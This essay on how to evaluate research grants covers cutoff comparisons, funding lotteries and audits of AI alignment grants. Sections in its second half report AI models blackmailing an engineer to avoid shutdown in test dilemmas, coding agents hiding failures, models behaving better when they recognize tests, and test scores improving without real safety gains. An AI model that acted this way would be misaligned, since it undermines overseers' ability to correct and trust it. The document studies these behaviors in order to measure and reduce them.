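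The first trial produced a misleading diagram. On September 6, 2026, the company tested a theory with eight links, running from training through knowledge of farming and health to wellbeing, on 19 household interviews from an example project. The software found 590 relevant passages and counted 572 as supporting the theory. But the diagram marked all eight links as unaddressed, because the drawing code used different names to look up the counts. A manager who trusted the diagram would have concluded that the theory had not been examined. The company corrected the fault and published an account of it.

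Even a correct diagram of these results could mislead, because the 56 to 100 passages supporting each link all came from the same 19 interviews. The software's overall verdict was "fully supported", which required only two supporting sources for each link. Causal Map itself calls this verdict close to uninformative. The company held no interviews back for a separate test, and it acknowledges that nothing in the trial shows the software would have reached a different verdict if the theory had been wrong. Coding the interviews cost about $4, so the company could afford to test a deliberately false theory, perhaps one with some of the arrows reversed, against the same 19 interviews and see how many passages the software counts in its favor.

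## Assessments of research grants with and without comparison groups

Research funders turn most applicants away and usually keep their applications on file. The rejected applicants can give an evaluator a rough idea of what the winners would have done without the money. The claim that a comparison group is impossible is therefore harder to defend for research grants than for a neighborhood initiative, though some funders have too few applicants for a comparison to show much.

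### Just above and just below the funding line

Evaluators can estimate the effect of a grant by following many researchers who ranked just above or just below the funding line and comparing how they fare. Suppose a panel ranks 100 proposals and has money for 20. The proposals in 20th and 21st place are probably about equally good, and a different reviewer might have swapped them. Comparing all the funded applicants with all the unfunded ones would be less reliable, because reviewers try to pick the better researchers, who might do better even without a grant.

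*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) applied this design to a Dutch program that gives €250,000 to researchers who recently finished a PhD. The table compares applicants ranked one or two places above the line with those one or two places below it.

| Later outcome | Just below the line | Just above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
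| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

After eight years, applicants just above the funding cutoff had also collected about €180,000 more in later grants than those just below it, not counting the original €250,000. The grant helped their careers but had no measurable effect on their publications or citations.

Narrow losers did worse later partly because they applied less often. About 25 percent of the narrow losers who applied for a mid-career grant won one, compared with 44 percent of the narrow winners who applied. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and still succeeded 25 percent of the time, about 15 percent of them would have won a mid-career grant instead of 10 percent. The rest of the gap may reflect reviewers' respect for an earlier award, although Bol and colleagues accept that the first grant may also have given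 winners the time and resources to write better proposals.

A theory-based evaluation of the Dutch winners alone would have seemed to support the obvious program theory, that the grant pays for research time, the time produces papers, and the papers win the next grant. Many winners did publish papers and win further grants. Only a comparison with the applicants just below the funding line shows that the grant did not measurably increase the number of papers.

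The economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren had found something similar in the United States. In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (2011), they estimated that a standard National Institutes of Health (NIH) grant, worth about $1.7 million, led to only one extra publication over five years, an increase of about 7 percent. They suggested that many rejected applicants had found money elsewhere.

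A British study published in 2026, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, also found that winners went on to raise more research income, but it found no other overall difference in academic results. Women who won grants were cited more than women who did not, while the difference among men was not statistically significant. A significant result for women but not for men does not by itself prove that the effects differ. The researchers weighted applicants by their recorded characteristics instead of comparing those close to a funding cutoff, so unrecorded differences could explain some of the results.

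### When the losers drop out

Comparing applicants just above and just below the funding line can mislead if researchers lose track of some of the unsuccessful ones. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared 561 junior scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant between 1990 and 2005 with 623 who narrowly missed one. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of 11 characteristics beforehand. Over the next ten years, the scientists in each group who remained active in the NIH system published about the same number of papers. But in the first five years, 16.1 percent of the near misses' papers were among the most cited 5 percent in their field and year, compared with 13.3 percent of the winners' papers.

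Wang and colleagues concluded that early failure appears to improve the scientists who persevere. However, a near miss raised the chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system by more than 10 percentage points, and the people who left may have been the weaker scientists.

A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose there are 100 winners and 100 near misses, everyone publishes equally often, and the grant has no effect on anyone's work. In each group, 20 percent of the papers by the 50 stronger researchers are highly cited, compared with 10 percent of those by the 50 weaker ones. If all the winners stay, 15 percent of their papers will be highly cited. If 20 of the weaker near misses give up, the figure for the remaining 80 will be just over 16 percent. The near misses will then look better than the winners, even though rejection did not improve anyone's work.

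Wang and colleagues anticipated this objection. They removed winners with few highly cited papers until both groups had lost the same share of people, and the near misses still did better. But a later study casts doubt on their explanation. *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science*, an announcement by the Research on Research Institute, summarizes an analysis of 109,624 applications to six funders in Europe and North America. As in the earlier study, among people close to the line who applied again, those rejected the first time had the better citation record between applications. The advantage disappeared when the researchers also counted people who never reapplied. They suggest that rejected applicants come back mainly when their work is going well. None of the six funders was the NIH, and the researchers had average citation rates rather than data on individual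 papers, so their analysis does not settle what happened in the American study.

The same analysis also measures selection bias. Across all applicants, 26 percent of those who won early-career funding later won again from the same funder, compared with 15 percent of those who lost, a gap of 11 percentage points. Among applicants near the funding line, the gap was only about 3 points. An evaluator who compared all winners with all losers would have overstated the effect nearly fourfold. Even the smaller gap is uncertain, with an estimated chance of about 9 percent that the true difference was zero or negative.

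### Drawing lots

Some funders now draw lots to choose among the proposals that reviewers judge good enough to fund. This creates a randomized experiment at little extra cost.

The Health Research Council of New Zealand began doing this in 2013. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) followed 88 of the council's applicants for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers and received 1.06 times as many citations. But the 95 percent interval for publications ran from 0.67 to 1.39, so the grants might have done anything from cutting output by a third to raising it by almost two-fifths. Philip Clarke, one of the researchers, called the results inconclusive in a summary from Oxford's Health Economics Research Centre and described the trial as an important proof of concept.

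The British Academy runs a much larger lottery, which has awarded grants of up to £10,000 in the humanities and social sciences since 2022. About 60 percent of applicants pass the quality threshold, according to the Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). In the 2025–26 round, the Academy received more than 1,200 applications and made 244 awards. If 60 percent passed again, nearly 500 people entered the draw and lost in that round, more than five times the total number of people in the New Zealand trial.

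So far, the British Academy has mainly reported who applies and who wins. Applications rose by about 70 percent, and the share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11 to 17 percent. The Academy extended the trial to 2028 partly because three years was too short to learn how the grants affected research. Even with so many applicants, the effect of a £10,000 grant may be too small to detect.

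### What Austrian grantees said and what the comparison found

The Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas program gives up to €175,000 for unconventional research that may well fail, and chooses projects partly by lottery. In *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF’s 1000 Ideas program*, Vingre, Machado and colleagues (2026) asked winners what would have happened without the grant and compared them with unsuccessful applicants. Few evaluations of research funding present both kinds of evidence side by side.

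Of the 61 winners who answered, 56 percent said that their project would not have happened at all without the grant, and 30 percent were unsure. Only 5 percent thought it would have gone ahead at the same scale and on the same schedule.

For the comparison, the evaluators measured how each group's publications changed after the funding decision, then subtracted the unsuccessful applicants' change from the winners'. They found little average effect on citations, on patents that cited the research, or on most measures of originality, but winners did begin to combine scientific fields in more unusual ways. This was one positive result among several measures, so I'd want to see it replicated before relying on it.

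Both sets of results can be right. Without the grant, a researcher might have dropped the unconventional project and done another that attracted just as many citations. The grant would then have been essential to the project but added nothing to the researcher's influence. A funder should therefore decide whether it wants its grants to make a difference to particular projects, to a researcher's total output, or to what the whole field learns.

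The comparison has weaknesses too. Too few proposals reached the lottery for a precise estimate of its effects, so the main analysis used all unsuccessful applicants, including those whom reviewers had rejected. Some projects were unfinished, and high-risk research may take many years to attract citations.

Vingre and colleagues are less careful about money that researchers raised later. In their summary, they credit the program with €47.5 million in further grants, about three euros for every euro spent. That figure comes from a reporting database that, according to a footnote, may include funding only partly linked to the original project. In the survey, 12 winners reported a total of about €6.2 million. Neither figure excludes money the winners would have raised anyway, and applicants who narrowly miss one grant often win another.

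The evaluation also shows how a program theory can become hard to disprove. Null results and abandoned approaches count as outputs under the theory, and the report has a section called "Failure as a sign of program success". If successful and failed projects both support the theory, the results of individual projects cannot count against it, even though a funder of risky research should expect failures.

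A better test is whether the program produces an unusually wide spread of results. Vingre, in *Funding high-risk research*, reports that citation outcomes varied more among 1000 Ideas projects than among the fund's conventional grants. This finding, which required a comparison with other grants, supports the claim that the program backs riskier research. It does not establish that the successes are valuable enough to outweigh the failures.

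### What rejected applicants cannot show

To compare applicants just above and just below the funding line, researchers need many applicants close to the line, recorded scores, and an outcome they can measure the same way for both groups. Many funders don't have a strict cutoff, because panels discuss the scores and sometimes overrule them. Researchers then have to estimate where the line was, which weakens the claim that applicants on either side of it are alike.

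Rejected applicants can find other money, so even a good comparison measures only the effect of this grant relative to whatever they found instead. In the American study, the average grant was worth $1.3 million over five years, but near misses received only $0.29 million less NIH funding than winners over that period. This is the right comparison for a funder that wants to know what its own grants add, but a government that used it to judge whether research funding as a whole is worthwhile could badly underestimate the benefit.

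It also provides the most information about the weakest proposals that won. A funder considering a slightly larger budget needs to know about these proposals, but they are weak evidence of what would have happened to the best applicant without a grant.

Comparing grant winners with losing applicants can miss benefits to the whole field. If a winner publishes free software that the losers also use, everyone's research improves and the gap between the groups shrinks. The same happens if a grant attracts new people to a subject and they become useful collaborators for the losers.

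Rare successes are also hard to compare between groups. Suppose one researcher in 200 makes a breakthrough with a grant, and one in 400 without it. In a study with 600 people in each group, we would expect three breakthroughs among the winners and one or two among the losers. By luck alone, the losers would do at least as well about a third of the time, even though the grant doubles a researcher's chances. If most of a funder's value comes from a few such results, a comparison of average citations may miss nearly all of it.

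### How people have assessed alignment grants

Assessments of grants and training in AI alignment have usually relied on expert judgment, publication records and what grantees say. An early example is *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021). Many of the fund's grants, though not all, were for work on risks from advanced AI. Sempere briefly searched Google and two online forums for each grantee, then judged how the project had gone compared with what he would have expected.

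| Sempere's judgment | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere left out another five grants because of possible conflicts of interest. Of the 23 he assessed, 11 (48 percent) met or exceeded expectations. If the six with very little information had all gone well, the figure would be 74 percent. He was right not to treat those six as failures, because when he followed up on some grants he found work that was unpublished or hard to find.

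Sempere did not estimate what grantees would have done without the money. He could therefore have given a top rating to a grant for excellent work that would have happened anyway, and a low rating to one that saved a modest project. He noticed that grantees who already had experience in the work they proposed tended to do better. They may also have been the most likely to do it without a grant, so a fund that used his ratings to choose future grantees could raise its success rate but lower its additionality.

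One of Sempere's examples is a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about alignment. Miles's videos averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere considered this very cheap, even after allowing for Miles's other income, but he did not estimate how much the audience would have grown without the grant. He also thought the value of the videos depended mainly on whether they led people to become researchers or donors or changed society more broadly, and he could not measure those effects.

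### Counting new researchers

Outcomes are easier to count for training programs, because participants either go on to work in AI safety or they don't. Holton and Yagudin's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (Arb Research, 2024) covers a program in which newcomers work in teams on a research project for several weeks. The camp's organizers commissioned the assessment. Holton and Yagudin disclosed that two of Arb's directors had attended the camp, although Holton investigated independently.

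The evaluators looked up the publications of 101 people from three past camps. Twenty-one had published nothing on AI before the camp and at least one paper afterward, not counting their camp project. The evaluators excluded those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight people whose careers the camp had plausibly changed. Twenty-four people, about a tenth of all past participants, also replied to a survey, and four of them said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research.

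Arb Research concluded that 5 to 10 percent of participants became researchers because of the camp, at a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per researcher. For each way of counting, the table uses the assessment's budget range of $60,000 to $300,000 a year for 100 participants.

| Who counts as a new researcher because of the camp | Share of participants | Cost per new researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who first published after the camp | 20.8% | $3,000–$14,000 |
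| Survey respondents who called the camp pivotal | 16.7% | $4,000–$18,000 |
| First-time authors without earlier research experience | 7.9% | $8,000–$38,000 |
| Survey respondents who called it pivotal, assuming it changed nobody else's career | 1.6% | $37,000–$187,000 |

The evaluators compared the camp with grants of about $53,000 each that pay people to learn alignment research for a year. The camp is cheaper by most of the counts in the table, but by the last it could cost more than three times as much. That last count is surely too low, because some of the people who ignored the survey must have benefited. The third count could also be too low, since the camp may have persuaded an experienced AI researcher to move into safety.

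None of these counts shows how many participants would have entered the field anyway. Arb Research acknowledges that people who apply to the camp are already interested in AI safety and may not have needed it. If four of the eight would have found another way in, the true cost would be double the estimate. The evaluators did not follow rejected applicants, who could have provided some evidence about this.

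MATS, a research fellowship that places about 120 people with mentors in each cohort, has relied more heavily on its alumni's opinions. In 2024, it surveyed people from its first four programs, and 72 of them (46 percent) replied. MATS reports that 78 percent of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program.

"Possibly" and "probably" could mean very different things. If "possibly" means a 30 percent chance that the paper depended on MATS and "probably" means 70 percent, the program would be responsible for between 23 and 55 percent of the publications, depending on how many people chose each word. Even if a paper would not have existed without MATS, the researcher might still have had a research career and, as in Austria, might have written a different paper.

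A later MATS survey, in 2025, had 123 respondents. The analysis includes the caveats that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply and that their views about the program's effect are subjective. These caveats are sensible, given that participants in job-training schemes were poor judges of those schemes' effects.

MATS might be large enough to compare applicants just above and just below its admission cutoff. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort, according to MATS's analysis of its admissions (2026), and for the first time a central process reviewed them all. If evaluators followed the last 60 people admitted and the first 60 turned away, and about 30 percent of each group were doing alignment research two years later, the estimated effect would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. With five cohorts of that size, the margin would fall to about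 7 points, which is enough to detect a large effect but not a small one.

Such a study would have the usual limits. Some of the people turned away would join other fellowships, and a count of researchers would not show whether their work made AI any safer. Even a study like this would not have been feasible for the Long-Term Future Fund in 2018 and 2019, because the two rounds that Sempere examined produced only 28 grants. Researchers in New Zealand had 88 people and a lottery, and still could not tell whether funding helped or hurt.

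## How to audit alignment grants in light of the objections

A foundation that makes a handful of AI alignment grants a year can't learn much by comparing the applicants it funded with those it rejected, but it can audit individual grants. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", and that is certainly true if success means a safer world. But a grant's program theory usually combines four claims, and a researcher can sometimes test one of them fairly cheaply with two copies of an AI model.

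### Four claims in one grant

| Claim | Evidence an auditor can look for | What usually stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Additionality: the work would not have happened without the money | Applications to other funders, what rejected applicants did, similar work elsewhere | What the grantees or other groups would have done |
| Technical result: the method does what the grantees say it does | Experiments by people outside the grant | Whether it works on other models and in other situations |
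| Adoption: other people use the result | Training records, code, engineers' accounts | Whether they would have used something equally good |
| Lower risk: adoption makes serious harm from AI less likely | Incident reports, tests of released models | Almost everything |

The technical claim is often the easiest to check because a researcher can copy a model, which she can't do with a person. She trains one copy with the new method and one without it, then gives both the same tests. The copy trained without the method supplies the counterfactual. Training results vary somewhat by chance, so she should repeat the comparison, but it works even if the grant wasn't awarded at random. The comparison doesn't show whether the method would exist without the grant.

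Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, show how thorough such tests can be. They had AI systems develop training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They then tested the best methods on a benchmark the AI systems had not trained against, in simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to develop their own methods, and the best automated methods did better.

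This is good evidence about the methods, but it makes additionality harder to claim for similar work. If an AI system can find a fix for a well-measured problem, a grant to find one is less likely to have been necessary. However, grantees usually have a year rather than eight hours, and the automated researchers worked only on problems that already had a benchmark.

Adoption is harder to check because AI companies rarely publish their training data. White and Phillips advise evaluators to look for "footprints" when a program's influence isn't credited to its funder. A footprint of a set of training examples might be an unusual phrase from the set that appears in the output of a company's model.

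An auditor can hardly observe the reduction in risk. The worst harms that alignment researchers worry about, such as people permanently losing control of AI systems, have never happened, so there is no past rate to compare with. A method that makes a model look safer could also lead a company to release it sooner or trust it with more dangerous tasks, so the auditor may not even know whether the grant raised or lowered the risk.

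### A test score that improved alone

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's attempts to train this behavior out of its models.

They first trained a model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faces a similar temptation and resists it. This reduced the average rate of misbehavior on three tests, covering blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, from 22 to 15 percent. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and to about 1 percent with a larger set of such examples.

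But training on cases like the tests did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. If a grant's program theory had named the test score as its intermediate outcome, an auditor who checked only that score would have reported near-complete success.

Kutasov and colleagues then trained a model on conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice. These conversations looked much less like the tests, but they produced the same improvement on the tests with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The resulting model also did better on the audits. In another experiment, the team trained a model on documents about how Claude should behave and on stories about admirable AIs. Its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Learning the test does not explain these results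 well, so they support the program theory much better than the first result does.

Training on test-like cases can also spoil the test. If the reading tutors drilled their pupils on the June paper, scores would rise and the town would lose its measure of how well the children read. Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model it trained on test-like cases. The model almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model trained with the newer methods. The comparison isn't clean, because the two models differ in other ways too. Even so, it shows that a company can improve a test score without gaining much of the safety people would infer from the score.

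Opus 4.5 scored zero on the blackmail tests, but Kutasov and colleagues do not treat this as a guarantee of safety, and they want other laboratories to repeat the work. An auditor should want that too, because the people who developed the methods also ran the tests.

### A program theory revised in public

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside an AI model. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet that a reliable "MRI for AI" would exist within five to ten years.

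On December 3, 2026, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed its priorities. The team had mainly aimed to understand fully how models work. It now concentrates more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read that reasoning may miss more. AI systems have also attacked real people and computer systems, and the team has put a lot of work into finding out why such things happen. (These attacks don't show that the training Kutasov and colleagues describe was useless, because nobody knows how many there would have been without it.)

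Read alone, the December announcement presents a sensible plan that fits recent events, which is unsurprising because the team wrote it afterward. The 2025 goal of reliably detecting most problems by 2027 is a harder test. Lindsey reports that new interpretability tools now support some of the monitors Anthropic uses, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. That seems well short of the goal. Yet an auditor could not quite mark it as missed, because "by 2027" might mean the start or the end of the year, and Amodei did not define "most". Nobody can settle the longer bet until the 2030s.

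Changing the plan was not necessarily a mistake. A year earlier, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) had announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team was making a similar move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering". Two rival companies gave up much the same aim, so it was probably harder than they had hoped.

An auditor may not learn that a group changed its plan. Suppose a foundation paid an outside group in 2025 to help explain models completely, and the group's final report says it set out to build monitoring tools. An auditor with the original application would ask when and why the plan changed, and what deadline the group set for the new one. For example, Lindsey's 6 to 18 months end between June 2027 and June 2028.

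Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* is a better model for grantees, because the page keeps old goals with their dates. In February 2026, the company set a goal of finding ways around its own safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public reward program combined. It gave a target date of January 1, 2027, said it had "moderate confidence" of success, and explained how it would compare the two sets of findings. It recorded the goal as complete on October 6. Readers can see that the company reports meeting the goal it originally set. However, the company judged its own success, and a foundation should have someone other than the grantee judge whether a goal was met.

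### Auditing a $200,000 grant

Suppose a foundation gives two researchers $200,000 for a year's work on AI coding agents, which write software with little supervision and sometimes hide that it doesn't work. The researchers plan to write training examples in which agents admit their failures. They expect agents trained on these examples to hide fewer failures. They also expect AI companies to adopt the examples and the companies' agents to become less dangerous as a result. Eighteen months later, the foundation hires an auditor. She largely follows the order that White and Phillips recommend for small-n evaluations, but also looks at rejected applicants.

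1. **Get the program theory as it stood at funding.** The auditor takes the dated application and the foundation's notes from the files. She doesn't rely on the researchers' memories of what they planned. If they revised the theory during the year, she collects every version.
2. **Fix the predictions and deadlines.** The foundation did this when it made the award. Within 12 months, agents trained on the examples should hide at most half as many failures as other copies of the same agents, on tests the researchers have never seen. Within 18 months, at least one company should use the examples to train a released model. If the application had promised only "more honest agents", the auditor would have had to choose figures before looking at the results, and to say in her report that she had done so.
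3. **Have an outsider write the strongest rival explanation.** The researchers might suggest that another university would have done the work, which is easy to check and probably false. The foundation instead pays an engineer who used to work at an AI company and has no stake in the grant. She writes that a lab would have built it anyway, because customers hate agents that hide failures, and that the lab would have had no reason to publish its work.
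4. **Check rejected applicants and parallel work.** The auditor finds out whether the applicants just below the funding line carried out their projects. She also searches for similar training examples from other groups, and checks when each group started.
5. **Gather evidence blind where possible.** Outside testers receive agents labeled A and B and don't know which had the new training. An interviewer asks company engineers what they changed to reduce hidden failures, and why, without mentioning the grant.
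6. **Report each claim separately.** If the auditor gave the grant a single grade, a good technical result could hide weak evidence of additionality.

When two teams are connected, similar work may be weak evidence that either project would have happened without the other. Three days before *Teaching Claude Why* appeared, *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) described another way of training models on documents about how they should behave, and it too reduced misbehavior in the fictional dilemmas. But the two teams shared three authors, and Li and Wichers worked in an Anthropic fellowship program. Similar work from an independent laboratory would be much better evidence.

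Blinding the testers doesn't help if the agent recognizes a test and behaves better because of it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats this as a separate problem, and the company also monitors its models during training and use. As a different precaution, Kutasov and colleagues experimented on models whose initial training had finished before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so that training data could not have included accounts of it.

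Suppose the ordinary agents hide 30 percent of their failures. Agents trained on the new examples hide 6 percent on the researchers' own tests. When outsiders create 500 new failures for each version, the trained agents hide 13 percent and the ordinary ones still hide 30. The reduction is 17 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5. The researchers have narrowly met their target, but their own tests overstated the improvement.

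One company also shows the auditor a dated record that it used the examples to train a model it released. The record confirms adoption, but the company changed many other things about the model at the same time.

### How confident to be about additionality

The auditor starts at even odds that the grant was necessary, meaning that the project would not have happened within 18 months without it. She finds three pieces of evidence and estimates how likely each would be if the grant was necessary and how likely if it wasn't. She divides the first probability by the second to get a likelihood ratio for each piece.

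| Evidence | Probability if the grant was necessary | Probability if it was not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers had told a colleague they would drop the project if they lost | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Three of the four applicants just below the funding line dropped their projects | 48% | 40% | 1.2 |
| Nobody else released similar training examples | 80% | 20% | 4 |

She multiplies the odds by each ratio, which gives 1.5 × 1.2 × 4 = 7.2. Odds of 7.2 to 1 equal a probability of 7.2 ÷ 8.2, or about 88 percent.

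But the 20 percent in the last row is based on the assumption that another group would have published its work. The engineer's rival explanation is that a company would have built something similar and kept it private. A company might also have planned to do this but stopped when the researchers released theirs for free. In either case, the auditor would probably find nothing. If she raises the 20 percent to about 62 percent, the last ratio drops to 1.3. The odds are then 1.5 × 1.2 × 1.3 = 2.34, and the probability is about 70 percent.

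The engineer might also persuade her that even odds were too generous a starting point. If she starts at 25 percent, the same evidence raises her estimate only to 44 percent. The difference matters to a foundation that makes many such grants. For each project that would not otherwise have happened, it would be paying about $228,000 if the right figure is 88 percent, $285,000 if it is 70, and $456,000 if it is 44.

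More evidence of the kind she already has won't help much. She should ask the companies what they were planning. Suppose one of the companies most likely to have built the examples lets her read its planning notes from before the release, and they contain nothing about hidden failures. If she judges that absence three times as likely when the grant was necessary as when it wasn't, the 70 percent goes back up to 88.

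All these probabilities are judgments, so the auditor should publish them and let readers substitute their own. The first two pieces of evidence would also partly repeat each other if, for example, the researchers and the rejected applicants all had trouble because one large funder had closed.

She also has to keep the deadline in the claim. If a company would have produced the same examples six months after the audit, the grant only made them available earlier. An earlier fix might be worth $200,000 in a field that moves this fast, but that is a different benefit from producing examples that would otherwise never have existed.

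### What the auditor can write

| Sentence | Can she write it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "On outside tests, agents trained on the examples hid 13 percent of failures, compared with 30 percent for other copies." | Yes | The testers compared copies of the same agents |
| "One company used the examples to train a released model." | Yes | She has seen a dated record |
| "There is about a 70 percent chance that the project would not have happened within 18 months without the grant." | Yes, if she shows her assumptions | The figure depends on the rival explanation and the starting odds |
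| "The company's agents hide fewer failures because of the grant." | No | The company made other changes and might have fixed the problem itself |
| "The grant reduced the risk from AI." | No | None of her evidence measures that risk |
| "The grant had no effect on the risk from AI." | No | She has no evidence for this either |

The auditor could still give the foundation her opinion about risk. She might argue that people will have trouble controlling agents that conceal their failures, so a method that makes concealment rarer is probably worth having. This argument is sensible, and the foundation presumably believed it when it made the grant. The audit has tested some of the argument's premises but not its conclusion, so she should present her opinion separately from the findings.

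The auditor should be just as strict about "contributed to". If she writes that the grant "contributed to safer AI", most readers will think she has found evidence of lower risk. If she knows only that the grant paid for a method that one company now uses, she should write that, even though it sounds less impressive.

### Would strict audits make funders timid?

A funder that expects an audit may choose projects that are likely to pass one. Research on how to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot check might produce nothing testable for years, while a new set of training examples can produce a score within months. Audits could make the field worse if they lead funders to move money from the first kind of project to the second.

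The results from Chen and colleagues strengthen this objection. They chose problems with public benchmarks because progress on them is easy to measure, and automated researchers already beat the human baseline on those problems. The easiest work to audit may therefore be work that a person or an AI system would have done without the grant. A funder that picks projects because they are easy to audit could get excellent technical results but little additionality.

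Foundations can reduce this danger by judging grantees on whether their reports are accurate, not on whether their projects succeeded. If a researcher says at the start that her idea has a one in five chance of working, then shows clearly and on time that it doesn't, she should get a good audit. Checking a technical claim doesn't always require an experiment. If the result is a mathematical argument, the foundation can pay a skeptical expert to look for flaws.

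A foundation can tolerate failure without treating every result as acceptable, which the Austrian program's theory came close to doing. Suppose a foundation makes 20 speculative grants and predicts that each has a 15 percent chance of producing something that other groups use. It should expect about three successes. If there are none, the foundation was either unlucky or too optimistic, and if its prediction was right, the chance of no successes was only 0.85²⁰, or about 4 percent. Seventeen failures would be no cause for concern, but 20 should make the foundation reconsider how it chooses projects.

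The foundation also doesn't need to audit every grant. It could require a dated page of predictions from every grantee and fully audit one grant in ten, chosen at random. Every grantee would then have a reason to keep good records, and the foundation couldn't show the auditor only its favorite projects.

### Pooling grants and drawing lots

Even in a perfect audit of one grant, the auditor has to guess how likely the grant was to make a difference before looking at the evidence from that case. Funders could base that guess partly on data if they pooled their records and compared applicants just above and just below their funding cutoffs.

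Suppose one funder has 15 applicants on each side of its funding line, and about 35 percent of each group are doing alignment research two years later. The margin of error on the difference would be about 34 percentage points, so the comparison would be nearly useless. If ten such funders pooled three years of applicants, each side would have 450 people and the margin would be about 6 points. The funders would have to define outcomes the same way, follow everyone for the same length of time, and get applicants' permission to use their data. They should also compare winners and losers within each funder, because an applicant on the borderline at one might be an obvious choice at another. Pooled records would also show which rejected applicants got money from another funder in the group.

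A lottery among borderline applicants would make the comparison more reliable. A funder with 100 applicants and money for 20 could fund its top 12, reject the bottom 72, and draw lots among the remaining 16 for the other eight grants. Funders who object that AI is advancing too quickly to turn good people away by chance would still choose for themselves in the cases they are most sure about, and they would lose little by drawing lots among the other 16 if the panel can't reliably rank them. The funder could eventually test the panel's ranking by checking whether the higher-ranked lottery winners did better than the lower-ranked ones.

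Both designs would improve audits of individual grants, though neither would show which grants made a difference. Suppose the pooled records show that 70 percent of rejected borderline applicants carried out their projects anyway. An auditor of another borderline project should then start with a chance of 30 percent or less that the grant was necessary, rather than even odds. The chance could be below 30 percent because a company might have done the work even if the applicants had not. She should also leave out her evidence about the four rejected applicants, because the pooled figure already covers people like them. Her other two ratios, 1.5 and 1.3, would raise the chance from 30 percent to about 46 percent, which is too low for her to write that the project probably depended on the grant.
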